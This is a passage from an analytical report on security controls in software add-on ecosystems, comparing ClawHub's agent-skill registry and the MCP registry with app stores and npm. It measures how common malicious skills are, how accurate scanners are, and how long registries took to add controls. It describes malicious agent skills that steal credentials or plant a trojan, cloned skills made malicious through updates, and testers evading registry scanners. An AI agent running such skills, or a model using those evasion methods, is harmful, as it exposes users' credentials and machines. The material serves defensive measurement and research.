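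Migration could also make OpenClaw's security appear to improve. If its least experienced users leave, it may have fewer victims even if its software and registry are no safer. The company-run directories use the same skill format and protocol as OpenClaw, so a developer whom OpenAI rejects can still offer the same skill or server to OpenClaw's remaining users.

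## How long each control took, and what brought it about

OpenAI makes publishers verify their identities before it lists their plugins. Google Play took almost fifteen years to require the same, and ClawHub still doesn't. The timing of mandatory vetting varied even more, since Apple had it when the App Store opened and npm went without it for sixteen years. A shocking attack may force operators to act, or a single owner may be able to act sooner than many manufacturers can. Platforms may also put growth first and add security once they dominate.

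### The delays side by side

The table shows how many months each control took, starting from the day the ecosystem opened to outside authors. "Not yet" means the control was not in place as of early December 2026, and a dash means it has no firm date.

| Ecosystem | Opened | First large abuse | First scanning | Mandatory vetting | Publisher verification | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
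| Firefox add-ons | before 2010 | 2010 or 2015 | by 2010 | by 2010 | — | not yet |
| Chrome extensions | November 2009 | by 48 | 0 | 0 | 110–121 | not yet |
| npm | 2010 | 96 | 102–182 | 193 | 144, high-impact packages only | not yet |
| Apple's App Store | July 2008 | 86 | 0, by people | 0 | — | not yet |
| Android Market, now Google Play | October 2008 | 28 | 40 | under 77 | 178 | not yet |
| Connected devices | no single date | September 2016 | not yet | not yet | not yet | under 120, from Mirai |
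| ClawHub | October 2025 to January 2026 | 0–4 | 0–4 | 4–14 | not yet | not yet |
| MCP registry | September 2025 | 0, through npm | not yet | not yet | 0, names only | not yet |

The npm figures are counted from the middle of 2010 and could be off by six months in either direction. ClawHub's delays are ranges because it must have opened between October 2025, when the skill format appeared, and late January, when attackers began uploading to it.

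For the catalogues, the last column shows whether a law requires anyone to check add-ons before users install them, and none of these histories includes such a law. Connected devices had no single launch date, so their figure is counted from Mirai's attack on Krebs's website. The EU's reporting duty began 120 months after that attack, but California and the UK had already passed laws against shared factory passwords.

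Android's row shows how we count months from a store's opening. Google opened its store on 22 October 2008 and announced its scanner in early February 2012, about 40 months later. It disclosed review before publication in March 2015, at 77 months, and said the practice had begun several months earlier. Identity checks reached Play's developers at 178 months. They reached apps from other companies' stores on 30 September 2026, at 215 months, or about 18 years, but only in four countries. If we counted Google's original $25 fee as verification, the figure for Play's developers would be zero instead of 178 months.

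### Do shocking incidents force action?

Some controls followed an attack so closely that the attack almost certainly prompted them. ClawHub began scanning eleven days after the first known uploads of malicious skills, and Unit 42 says that the published findings about those skills prompted the change. GitHub produced its plan for npm eight days after it learned of the Shai-Hulud worm.

Longer gaps are much weaker evidence, because attacks are common. If large attacks on an ecosystem happened at random about once a year, about 63% of dates would fall within twelve months after an attack (1 − e⁻¹), but only 3% within eleven days. Google announced Android's scanner eleven months after DroidDream, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether DroidDream was the reason.

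Attacks led to announcements more than to enforcement. npm began requiring two-factor authentication for its most important maintainers about four years after the eslint-scope attack, and only after another series of account hijackings. GitHub still hasn't completed the token restrictions it promised days after Shai-Hulud. Rules like these burden honest developers far more than ClawHub's first scan did.

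ClawHub also had help that Google lacked in 2012, because VirusTotal already had a scanner and offered to connect it. ClawHub's speed may therefore be due as much to the available tools as to the shock of the attack. A few controls came about without an attack. Apple reviewed apps from the start, and PyPI stopped accepting new files for old releases before anyone had confirmed an attack that used this method.

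### Does a single owner act sooner?

Connected devices are the best evidence that ownership matters. Apple could impose review from the first day, but no single company controlled the connected-device market, so only governments could impose rules on every manufacturer.

But an owner who can impose a control may choose not to. Google owned Android Market and let anyone publish there without review for about six years. GitHub bought npm in 2020 and didn't make packages wait for a scan until six years later. PyPI had far fewer resources than GitHub but acted sooner on two-factor login.

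Ownership seems to matter more once the owner has decided on a change, though the owner still has to weigh how many developers it is willing to upset. Google took less than seven months to go from announcing that Chrome on Windows would accept only extensions from its store to enforcing the rule. But it took almost seven years to retire the old extension format, because so many extensions depended on it.

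### Growth first, security later

Owners may have economic reasons to wait. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecure software often results from bad incentives as well as technical weakness. He started from three features of software markets. A product becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. The first copy is expensive to make, but further copies cost almost nothing. Customers who have invested in a product find it costly to switch.

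Together these features tend to produce one dominant firm, so firms benefit from entering the market early. A new platform has to attract developers even more than users, because users come for the applications. Compulsory security makes applications harder to write, so if one platform requires it and a rival doesn't, developers may go to the rival, and users will follow them. Anderson therefore considered the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many markets.

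His example was Windows. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator rights or needed other dangerous powers, so the controls often made no difference. Looking back in *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) wrote that the cause was Microsoft's need to win over developers to beat the Mac and OS/2, IBM's rival operating system, rather than carelessness by its engineers.

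Buyers might correct this if they could recognise good security, but they usually can't. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and once buyers notice that only bad cars are on offer, the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a registry that spends heavily on checking add-ons gains little if users can't distinguish it from a careless one.

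Anderson and Moore say in *Information Security Economics* that once a vendor dominates its market, it adds security partly to lock its customers in. It may even add more security than they need, designed to make leaving harder.

Android fits this account well. Google let developers publish without approval while the store was new, imposed identity checks once Play was well established, and later extended them to other companies' stores. F-Droid's complaint that Google is taking control of rival distribution is close to what Anderson and Moore would predict. But success also attracts criminals, and a company that cared only about protecting users might tighten its rules at the same stage, so we can't infer Google's motive from the dates.

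The order in which controls arrived is better evidence for Anderson's account than the length of any one delay. Most catalogues adopted automated scanning, which requires little work from honest authors, before strict identity rules, which require every author to provide documents or use new login equipment. Anderson also expected platforms to leave much of the security work to users. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* tells ClawHub's users to "install only content you understand and trust", which is difficult for people who needed help installing OpenClaw.

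Connected devices fit the same pattern. Anderson cited the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 to protect their own computers but not even $1 to stop those computers being used to attack Amazon. Fifteen years later, the Mirai botnet of hijacked connected devices depended on the same attitude.

Apple is the clearest exception, because it imposed strict review when its store was new and attracted developers anyway. Developers may have put up with the delay because iPhone owners were such valuable customers, but an argument that can explain both open publishing and strict review after the fact is hard to prove wrong. ClawHub fits only partly. It opened without checks and began holding new skills for a scan only after its fastest growth had passed. But the same skills run in dozens of competing products, so ClawHub has little power to lock anyone in and can't have added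 mandatory vetting because it was commercially dominant.

The growth explanation still accounts for more of the table than the other two. It explains why Google and GitHub waited even though they had the power to act, and why they introduced the most burdensome rules late. Attacks better explain the timing of ClawHub's first scan and GitHub's 2025 plan.

### Does software become safer with age?

An ecosystem might also become safer without stricter rules if developers remove old flaws faster than they add new ones. Ozment and Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* (2006) using OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They collected 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years and searched the code's history for the version in which each first appeared.

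Of these flaws, 87 were already in the first version studied. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Only one of seven statistical models fitted the data acceptably. It estimated that the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and that two-thirds of the older flaws had been found. But finding half of them took at least 2.6 years.

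OpenBSD was a favourable case because its developers worked hard at finding flaws. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of how many people were looking, so some of the fall could reflect less searching. Rescorla's earlier paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out a constant rate of discovery in other software. But later evidence supports Ozment and Schechter's result. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. It found that both programs became safer with time, although newer code was not necessarily safer than older code.

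*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) looked instead at the first months after a release, using 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, browsers and servers. For each release, it compared the time until the first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the time from the first flaw to the second. If flaws are easiest to find when software is new, the first wait should usually be shorter.

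The wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and second in 431 releases, or 62%. The median first wait was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. Clark and colleagues called this early period a honeymoon and attributed it to attackers' unfamiliarity with the software. In 77% of cases the first flaw also affected earlier versions, so attackers had often found an old mistake that had gone unnoticed for years in reused code.

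The honeymoon is less reliable than those figures suggest. About a fifth of the first flaws were already public when the new version came out, so those versions had no honeymoon. When Clark and colleagues accounted for those cases, the median ratio fell to 1.0. Successive releases of one program also share much of their code, so the 700 releases amount to far fewer than 700 independent tests.

The two studies measure different things and are compatible, since old code can gradually lose its flaws while attackers get better at finding those that remain. Anderson's 2001 paper illustrates why even a large lead in testing may not protect users. Suppose a program has a million bugs and a tester needs a billion hours, on average, to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, or 1% of the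 total, so there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. Anderson gave these figures as 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his assumptions produce the smaller numbers, which strengthen his point.

These findings apply more to OpenClaw itself than to ClawHub. OpenClaw's developers can keep repairing the same program, although the benefit will be smaller if they rewrite it often. In OpenBSD, at least 61% of the code in the last version studied had not changed since the first. ClawHub has no such stable core, because strangers add new skills and rewrite old ones every day. Testers also can't eventually clear out malicious skills as they might accidental bugs, because attackers can keep writing new ones.

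### What the ecosystems had in common

Scanning came before strict identity rules at Chrome, Android and ClawHub. The order is less clear at npm, where GitHub began scanning packages sometime after 2019 and required a second login factor for important packages in 2022. The MCP registry is an exception because it checked who owned a name from the start and still scans nothing.

Attackers also responded to controls in similar ways. Once it became harder to publish obvious malware, they took over trusted accounts, as with Cyberhaven's Chrome extension and npm's Axios package, or used updates to make approved software malicious, as with the cloned skills that Zenity Labs found.

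A campaign that began in July 2026 combined several of these methods. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that AIR Security, a security company, found altered copies of popular skills for coding agents. The copies ran a genuine, validly signed updater from the text editor Notepad++, which loaded a malicious file from the same folder. The attackers also used a stolen GitHub token to put the malware into 20 real developers' repositories. The catalogue skills.sh still listed one malicious skill with passes from three security audits.

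The ecosystems differed most in their use of human reviewers. Apple's reviewers looked at every app from the start, Android added review later, and Mozilla moved partly away from it. npm and ClawHub have never had people check everything before release. Apple, Firefox and Chrome can also refuse software that hasn't gone through an approved process, a protection that npm and OpenClaw lack.

Controls with the same name can also differ in strength. OpenClaw expected ClawHub's three scanners to flag mostly the same skills, but all three agreed on only 468 of 67,453. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally rated malicious, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged 14. Some disagreement is healthy because the scanners look for different things. But ClawHub relied mainly on VirusTotal in February, so its first scan covered much less than the system it had by June. The 0–4 months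 in the table is the time ClawHub took to begin scanning, regardless of how well it scanned.

### Few cases and uncertain dates

Eight rows are too few to test three explanations statistically, particularly when the rows aren't independent. Google ran both Chrome's store and Android's, and npm adopted trusted publishing after PyPI had shown that it worked. Newer ecosystems can copy older ones, so even a clear difference in their delays might come from the year they opened rather than from who owned them or how badly attackers hit them.

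Some of these delays depend heavily on the starting event. Firefox blocked unsigned add-ons about 73 months after Mozilla removed Mozilla Sniffer in July 2010, but only 18 months after Mozilla described the much larger wave of search hijackers in 2015. ClawHub's first scan came eleven days after the earliest known malicious uploads and six days after Koi's audit, which VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* dates to 1 February. Abuse can also go unnoticed for years. Apple's 86 months is the time until researchers exposed a large attack, and they may have missed earlier ones.

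End dates are uncertain too. ClawHub's *Security + Moderation* says that new uploads stay pending until an automated review finishes, but it is undated, so it doesn't show when vetting became mandatory. The "not yet" entries also cover very different lengths of time. ClawHub has gone without publisher verification for at most fourteen months, less than a tenth of the time Google Play took to introduce it.

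The most serious problem is that the table covers only famous cases, which became famous because they grew large and, for the most part, survived a serious attack. The table omits ChatGPT's first plugin store, which had strict review from the beginning and closed after about a year. Including it would add another time of zero for mandatory vetting, this time from a store that failed. Nobody has counted the smaller catalogues that closed after an attack, or those that never added controls because nobody attacked them.

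## How to count incidents, and which measures to track

To judge whether controls made anyone safer, we need to know how common malicious skills were before and after operators added the controls, not just the dates they were added. Published estimates for early 2026 differ about a hundredfold, and much of the gap comes from what each study counted as bad. An ecosystem can therefore seem to improve or get worse just because the criteria changed.

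### Why estimates run from 0.16% to 17%

The lowest estimate, 0.16% of skills, comes from *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which counted a skill as malicious only if it did something harmful and showed signs of deliberate abuse. The team collected 98,380 skills from two catalogues, skills.rest and SkillsMP, in January 2026. They searched the files and found suspicious patterns, such as code that reads stored passwords, in 4,287 skills. They then ran each of those skills in an isolated container with fake credentials as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

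The file search alone would have given a rate of 4.4%, which is 27 times as high. Yang and colleagues later rechecked the 157 skills and judged only 95 malicious, which would lower the estimate to about 0.1%. They considered 34 of the others harmless and the rest risky or unclear in intent. But Liu and colleagues also missed some attacks. They reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious but unconfirmed skills and found that 1.9% were malicious. At that rate, the full group would contain almost 80 more malicious skills. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that never ran during the test, so the test couldn't show what those skills would do.

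The highest estimate comes from the antivirus company Bitdefender, whose *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills analysed in the first week of February behaved maliciously. Bitdefender doesn't state how many skills it analysed or what test it used to identify malicious ones, so nobody can repeat the measurement.

*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk, examined 3,984 skills, almost all from ClawHub, as of 3 February. The team confirmed by hand that 76 of them, or 1.9%, were malicious. This is an undercount, because the team did not have time to review everything its software flagged, according to its technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026). *ClawdPwned* also found 1.9% by a different test, comparing 2,556 skills with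 a list of common risks in language-model software and classifying 49 as "likely malicious". It also reports that 92.4% of malicious skills disclosed sensitive information, but no whole number out of 49 gives that percentage, so it presumably refers to a different group.

Two later studies covered far more of ClawHub. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, used software to pick out 2,473 suspicious skills from a snapshot of 66,157, ran them, and confirmed 627 by hand. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* compares what 49,943 skills claimed to do with what their code and instructions would do. Software found at least one mismatch in 80% of them, most often because of poor documentation. It classed 5.0% as containing a multi-step attack, such as reading a password and then sending it out, and another 16.8% as containing a single hostile-looking step. Unit 42 calls the flagged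 skills candidates for review and did not confirm that they were attacks.

| Study | Skills and date (2026) | What counted as bad | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from skills.rest and SkillsMP, January | Harmful when run, and deliberate according to two reviewers | 0.16% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 from ClawHub, 20 April | Malicious according to reviewers, after software picked candidates | 0.95% |
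| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, mainly from ClawHub, 3 February | Malicious payload confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 from ClawHub, early in the year | "Likely malicious" under a list of common risks | 1.9% |
| Unit 42 | 49,943 from ClawHub, early in the year | Software predicted a multi-step attack | 5.0% |
| Koi | 2,857 from ClawHub, 1 February | Malicious, with every finding checked | 12% |
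| Bitdefender | Number not stated, first week of February | "Malicious behavior", test not stated | 17% |

Four of these studies examined the same registry at about the same time, yet their rates ranged from 1.9% to 17%. Sampling dates matter because attackers uploaded skills in bursts, but the dates can't explain why Koi found 341 malicious skills and Snyk's team confirmed 76 in a larger sample two days later. Unlike Koi's team, Snyk's did not check all its findings.

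The percentage of listings that are malicious also depends heavily on how many times a few people uploaded nearly the same skill. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public copies of ClawHub, 81% of them from two accounts. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates, only 193 remained. Two publishers account for 88% of the skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed as malicious, and one actor accounts for 54% of those that Liu and colleagues confirmed.

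The total used to calculate the share of malicious skills can also mislead. Confirmed malicious skills rose from 341 in Koi's audit to 627 in Zhao and colleagues' snapshot, while their share fell from 12% to under 1% because the registry had grown. The snapshot may also include withdrawn skills, because it is larger than the registry that Xiong and Zhang found two months later. Its largest malicious publisher also contributed 354 skills, the same number that *ASTELD* attributes to that account in the February campaign.

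Later papers sometimes combine a count from one date with a total from another. *SkillGate* (2026) repeats a report that 1,184 malicious packages made up "roughly 20%" of listed skills. That share implies a registry of about 5,900 skills, but ClawHub already had more than 10,700 in mid-February.

### Vulnerable, suspicious or malicious

Much higher percentages usually refer to weaknesses, which an honest author can introduce by mistake. An earlier study cited by Liu and colleagues found potentially risky patterns in 26.1% of skills. Snyk found at least one critical issue in 13.4% of its sample. Neither figure is an estimate of how many authors were attackers.

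Even "malicious" can cover different kinds of harm. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser-automation skill that ClawHub rated malicious because it openly promoted evading websites' bot detection. ClawHub had good reason to refuse it, but the likely victims were the websites, not the person who installed it.

Many suspicious-looking skills turn out to fit their stated purpose. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) examined skills that marketplaces had flagged with warnings, which made up 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. They suspected that scanners were flagging skills without checking the projects they belonged to. They therefore compared each flagged skill's description with the documentation and code of the GitHub repository that contained it, and considered the project's age, activity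 and popularity. Of 2,887 pairs of skill and repository, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

Yang and colleagues describe a false alarm in which a detector blocked a skill that makes phone calls because it sent its API key, a password for software, back to the service that had issued it. The service uses the key to recognise its customer. More than a third of the false-alarm findings they examined involved access to credentials or local settings. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library for researchers, reports the same pattern in the library's own scan results. Of 34 critical findings, 28 came from three rules that flag packages that both read a setting from the computer and contact the network.

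The 0.52% is a share of only the flagged pairs that had a repository to examine, so it can't be compared with the percentages in the table. A matching repository is also weak evidence that a skill is benign, since an attacker can write a project to match it. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories, affecting 121 skills, that someone else could have taken over. Their result is strong evidence that the marketplaces' warnings greatly overstated how common malicious skills were, but it doesn't show that every skill with a plausible project is safe.

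### How accurate the scanners are

Xiong and Zhang tested the three scanners whose results ClawHub displayed in June: one based on a language model, one that searches for known code patterns, and VirusTotal. All three returned a usable verdict on 61,990 skills, and their verdicts differed on 23,702 of them, or 38%.

Disagreement shows that some of the scanners must be wrong, but not which ones. To find out, Xiong and Zhang needed human judgements of exactly the files that the scanners had seen. They kept only skills whose current version matched a copy archived by 20 March, which left 276. From these they drew 180, chosen to cover every combination of scanner results. Two annotators judged each skill without seeing those results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged 69 skills and passed 111. Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent all 276.

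| Scanner | Sensitivity: share of problem skills it flagged | Specificity: share of acceptable skills it passed | Precision: share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
| Code patterns | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |

The annotators would have flagged an estimated 24.16% of the skills that none of the scanners flagged, so combining the scanners would still have missed these skills.

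These rates describe less than half a percent of the skills that all three scanners covered. The pool consists of older skills that had not changed since March, so we can learn little from it about new uploads or updates, which attackers often use. More importantly, the annotators flagged skills that warranted human review, for instance because they handled private data or money without adequate safeguards. A flag did not mean that a skill's author was malicious, so VirusTotal's 25% is not its detection rate for malware.

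Tests that label skills as malicious or harmless produce very different results, even for the same scanner. When Yang and colleagues ran Cisco's skill scanner without a language model, it caught 36.1% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 12.0% of harmless ones. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), it caught 91% of malicious skills (73 of 80) but also flagged 55% of harmless ones (33 of 60). In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), it caught 2.5% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless ones. The tests used different samples, settings and rules for what counted as an alarm, so users learn very little from a detection rate that a registry advertises without those details.

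Testers in 2026 also got unsafe skills past registry scanners. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) found that some simpler checks missed up to 89% of malicious skills.

### Why most alarms about a rare threat are false

The share of a scanner's alarms that are correct depends on how common the threat is as well as on the scanner. Xiong and Zhang's rates imply that about 39% of the skills in their pool warranted review. Because that share was so high, the language-model scanner could wrongly flag almost a fifth of the acceptable skills and two-thirds of its alarms would still be correct.

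Malice is much rarer, and we can't use the same rates for it because the labels meant "warrants review". Yang and colleagues' labels did mean malice. The best detector they tested overall, skill-vetter, caught 93.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. If *p* is the malicious share of the registry, *s* the share of malicious skills caught and *f* the share of harmless skills wrongly flagged, then:

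share of alarms that are right = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table applies this to a registry of 10,000 skills, using three of the published estimates for *p*.

| Malicious share | Malicious skills | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (Bitdefender) | 1,700 | 1,581 | 523 | 75% |
| 0.95% (Zhao and colleagues) | 95 | 88 | 624 | 12% |
| 0.16% (Liu and colleagues) | 16 | 15 | 629 | 2% |

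The scanner is equally good in every row, but its alarms go from mostly right to almost always wrong. At the lowest estimate, at least half its alarms would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless skill in 670. It currently wrongly flags about one in 16.

The total number of alarms is also a poor measure of progress. Between the last two rows, malicious skills fall by more than 80%, from 95 to 16, but alarms fall by only about 10%, from 712 to 644. If a registry published only its number of alarms, the public might not notice that it had nearly eliminated malware.

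### Counts that rise because detection improves

Adding a scanner can sharply raise the number of flagged skills even when the skills themselves haven't changed. In the 31 May snapshot of ClawHub that Koc and colleagues describe, VirusTotal and the code-pattern scanner together flagged 9,073 of 67,453 skills. Adding NVIDIA's SkillSpector raises the total to 35,600, almost four times as many. SkillSpector often flags a skill only because it is powerful, so most of the increase is not newly discovered malware.

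The same thing can happen with genuine malware. Suppose a registry has 200 malicious skills in January and its scanner catches 30% of them, or 60. By July it has only 100, but a better scanner catches 90 of them. Reported malware has risen by 50% even though the actual amount has halved. If somebody kept a copy of January's registry, running July's scanner on it would find about 180 malicious skills, compared with 90 in July, which would show the improvement.

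### Nine measures

The measures below cover both the registry and the agent framework. Several have no current reading because nobody has published the necessary data.

| Measure | Formula | Data source | Latest reading | Sign of hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious installs per million | Installs of add-ons later confirmed malicious ÷ all installs × 1,000,000 | Install logs and removal records | None for ClawHub; under 10,000 for Chrome's store in 2024, according to Google | Falls |
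| Days from publication to removal | Median days that a malicious version was available | Version history and removal records | No median; 604 of 627 malicious ClawHub skills were no longer identifiable 86 days after Zhao and colleagues' snapshot | Falls |
| Installs from verified publishers | Installs from publishers with a proven identity ÷ all installs | Publisher records and install logs | None on ClawHub, which has no identity check; over 99% on Android, according to Google | Rises |
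| Installs checked beforehand | Installs of versions that passed a check before release ÷ all installs | Scan and release times | No percentage; ClawHub was holding all new releases by 25 November 2026 | Rises |
| Problems missed by checks | Problem skills in a random sample of those that passed ÷ sample size | Independent human review | 24% warranted review in a small, older pool (Xiong and Zhang) | Falls |
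| Time to patch | Days from first report to fix, and from fix to half of installations updated | Security advisories and version counts | Three or four days to fix OpenClaw's best-known flaw; no figure for updates | Falls |
| Exposed installations | Installations confirmed reachable from the internet by one fixed search | Internet scans | 63,070 for OpenClaw on 31 March 2026 | Falls |
| Repeat offenders | Malicious add-ons from people already banned ÷ all malicious add-ons | Ban records and shared attack servers | None published | Falls |
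| Access for outsiders | Kinds of registry data that outsiders can obtain ÷ kinds on a fixed list | The registry's website and data releases | About three of six for ClawHub in mid-2026 | Rises |

**Malicious installs per million** is the most useful of these measures, as installation rates were for Android. ClawHub's skills had 62.3 million downloads by 22 June, according to Xiong and Zhang. If the 206 skills ClawHub rated malicious had each received the median 515 downloads, the rate would have been about 1,700 per million. One family with 1.7 million downloads, like the one Zenity Labs found, would alone have produced a rate of roughly 27,000. Because a single incident can account for more malicious installs than hundreds of small ones, a registry should publish the largest incidents separately.

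Downloads are also an imperfect substitute for installs because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn, publishers can inflate them. The rate includes only malware that somebody has found, so the registry should revise old figures whenever it discovers more. Otherwise the most recent month will always look safest.

**Days from publication to removal** should start at publication, because starting at a researcher's report leaves out the time before anyone noticed the skill. Liu and colleagues found that registries removed 93.6% of the reported skills within 30 days, which measures how well the registries responded rather than how long users were at risk. The median can also rise when users become safer, for example when a registry starts searching its old listings and removes malware that has been there for a year. Grouping skills by month of publication would avoid this, as long as the registry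 also counts those it has not yet removed.

Removal from a catalogue may not end the danger either. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) studied malicious packages for the programming language Go, whose developers can download copies of packages from a separate service called a proxy. At least 1,577 malicious files had reached the proxy before they disappeared from GitHub. Copies also remain on users' machines, as they did with postmark-mcp.

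**The share of installs from verified publishers** is easy to inflate by weakening the meaning of "verified". Xiong and Zhang found that 99.82% of ClawHub listings named an owner, but an account name doesn't prove who controls it. The measure can also rise because one large company's skills become popular, while small publishers remain as anonymous as before. It doesn't detect hijacked accounts, such as the one behind Cyberhaven's malicious Chrome extension.

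**The share of installs checked beforehand** doesn't show how good the checks are. Yang and colleagues found that ClawHub's own rule-based engine never blocked a harmless skill but caught only 7.4% of malicious ones. A registry that relied on that engine alone could still report that it had checked every install. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) similarly notes that "rated clean" does not mean "verified benign". The share should also include skills that users copy from other websites, which a registry's own records leave out.

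**Problems missed by checks** is therefore a necessary additional measure. Reviewers take a random sample of approved skills and look for problems the scanners missed. The result depends on how strict the reviewers are, so they need to keep the same written standard from year to year. They also need a large sample to look for malware. If 0.16% of approved skills were malicious, a random sample of 180 would have about a 75% chance of containing none (0.9984^180), so a clean result would be almost no evidence that the approved skills were free of malware.

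**Time to patch** includes both the time a project takes to release a fix and the time users take to install it, because a fix protects only the users who install it. A project can make the first look shorter by counting many trivial flaws, or by measuring from when it announces a flaw instead of when it first learns of it. Grouping flaws by severity and measuring from the earliest report would make both harder to do.

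Counts of **exposed installations** from different searches aren't comparable, so the 55,561 that Holzbauer and colleagues cite from the search engine Shodan can't show a fall from the 63,070 in Censys's data. Even a real fall could mean that people had stopped using OpenClaw, so ideally the count would be reported with an estimate of all active installations.

**Repeat offenders**, who return after a ban, are easily confused with prolific ones. The two publishers responsible for most of the malicious skills in Zhao and colleagues' study may have uploaded everything before anyone banned them. Bitdefender linked 199 skills to a single user in the first week of February, but that doesn't show that bans had failed. Someone who returns under a new name will look like a newcomer, so the count of repeat offenders can be lowest where identity checks are weakest. Investigators can partly correct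 for this by linking accounts that use the same attack server. As they get better at it, the number of known repeat offenders will rise.

**Access for outsiders** matters because independent researchers need data to check all the other measures. The fixed list could include current skill files, download counts, scan results, comments, an archive of old versions, and removal dates with reasons. In mid-2026 researchers could get only the first three from ClawHub, and Zhao and colleagues inferred removals by seeing which skills had disappeared.

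Opening the data may make a registry look worse at first, because more people will find and publish problems. A single release can also go out of date within weeks. The dataset from Koc and colleagues was an improvement, but they withheld the labels for skills that people had verified as malicious. Those labels would be especially useful to outsiders testing ClawHub's scanners.

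## What the record predicts for agent frameworks

Google took about six years to start checking Android apps before publishing them. npm took sixteen years to start holding packages until they were scanned, and ClawHub took at most fourteen months to do the same for skills. The official MCP registry has been open for fifteen months and still has no such check. The first three delays average almost eight years, but npm accounts for two-thirds of their total, and the average excludes the MCP registry.

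### Estimating a wait that isn't over

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for data like these. Medical researchers use it when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know only how long each of those patients has survived so far, and leaving them out would make typical survival look too short. Similarly, the MCP registry doesn't yet require vetting, so we know only how long it has gone without that requirement.

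The most common version, the Kaplan–Meier method, follows a group from the start. Each time a catalogue adopts the control, we divide one by the number of catalogues still waiting and lower the share without the control by that fraction. The MCP registry counts as waiting until month 15 and then leaves the group, because we don't know whether it will adopt the control after that. The table covers the four catalogues that opened without mandatory vetting and have usable dates.

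| Months since opening | What happened | Catalogues still waiting just before | Share without vetting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–14 | ClawHub adopted vetting | 4 | 75% |
| 15 | The MCP registry's record ends | 3 | 75% |
| About 76 | Android's store adopted vetting | 2 | 37.5% |
| 193 | npm adopted vetting | 1 | 0% |

The median wait is about 76 months, or a little over six years. This is when the share first drops to half or less.

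The median wait for vetting changes a lot if we include Apple's App Store and Chrome's store, which had vetting from the first day. The share of stores still without vetting then falls to exactly 50% when ClawHub adopts it, so the median could be anywhere between ClawHub's wait and Android's. If we also add OpenAI's first plugin store, the median is ClawHub's wait, which is fourteen months at most. Six years is the fairer comparison for registries such as SkillsMP that have already opened without checks.

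However, four cases are too few to estimate the median precisely. Each wait has an even chance of being shorter than the true median, so the chance that all four fall on the same side of it is 2 × (½)⁴, or 12.5%. We can therefore be 87.5% confident that the true median lies between the shortest wait, which is at most fourteen months, and the longest, which is at least sixteen years. This assumes that the four cases are independent and comparable, which is doubtful.

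A monthly rate is more useful for forecasting. The four catalogues spent a total of about 298 months without mandatory vetting, and three of them adopted it, a rate of about 1% a month. At that rate, a registry without vetting today has a 12% chance of adopting it by the end of 2027 and a 22% chance by the end of 2028. These figures are only starting points, because some differences between agents and phones or packages raise the chances and others lower them.

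### Checking a skill costs almost nothing

ClawHub's developers could use scanners that other companies had built and copy controls that older registries had tried. They offered trusted publishing for plugins within ClawHub's first year, while npm took fifteen years to introduce it. Language models have also made it easy to review instructions written in ordinary prose.

*SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to score each skill for maliciousness. The model reads the SKILL.md file together with the statement "This AI agent skill is malicious" and estimates how well the file supports that statement. A registry can then choose the score above which a person must review the skill. The model scored 1,000 skills in about four and a half minutes on part of one graphics processor.

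| Method | Time per skill | Cost per 1,000 skills | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen | 0.27 seconds | No fee per skill | Huang and colleagues |
| General chat models asked for a verdict | Not given | $0.80–8.80 | Huang and colleagues |
| Language-model review of instructions | 5.3 seconds (median) | Not given | Gandhi and colleagues |
| skill-vetter with the open model Qwen3.6 | 78 seconds | $1.16 | Yang and colleagues |
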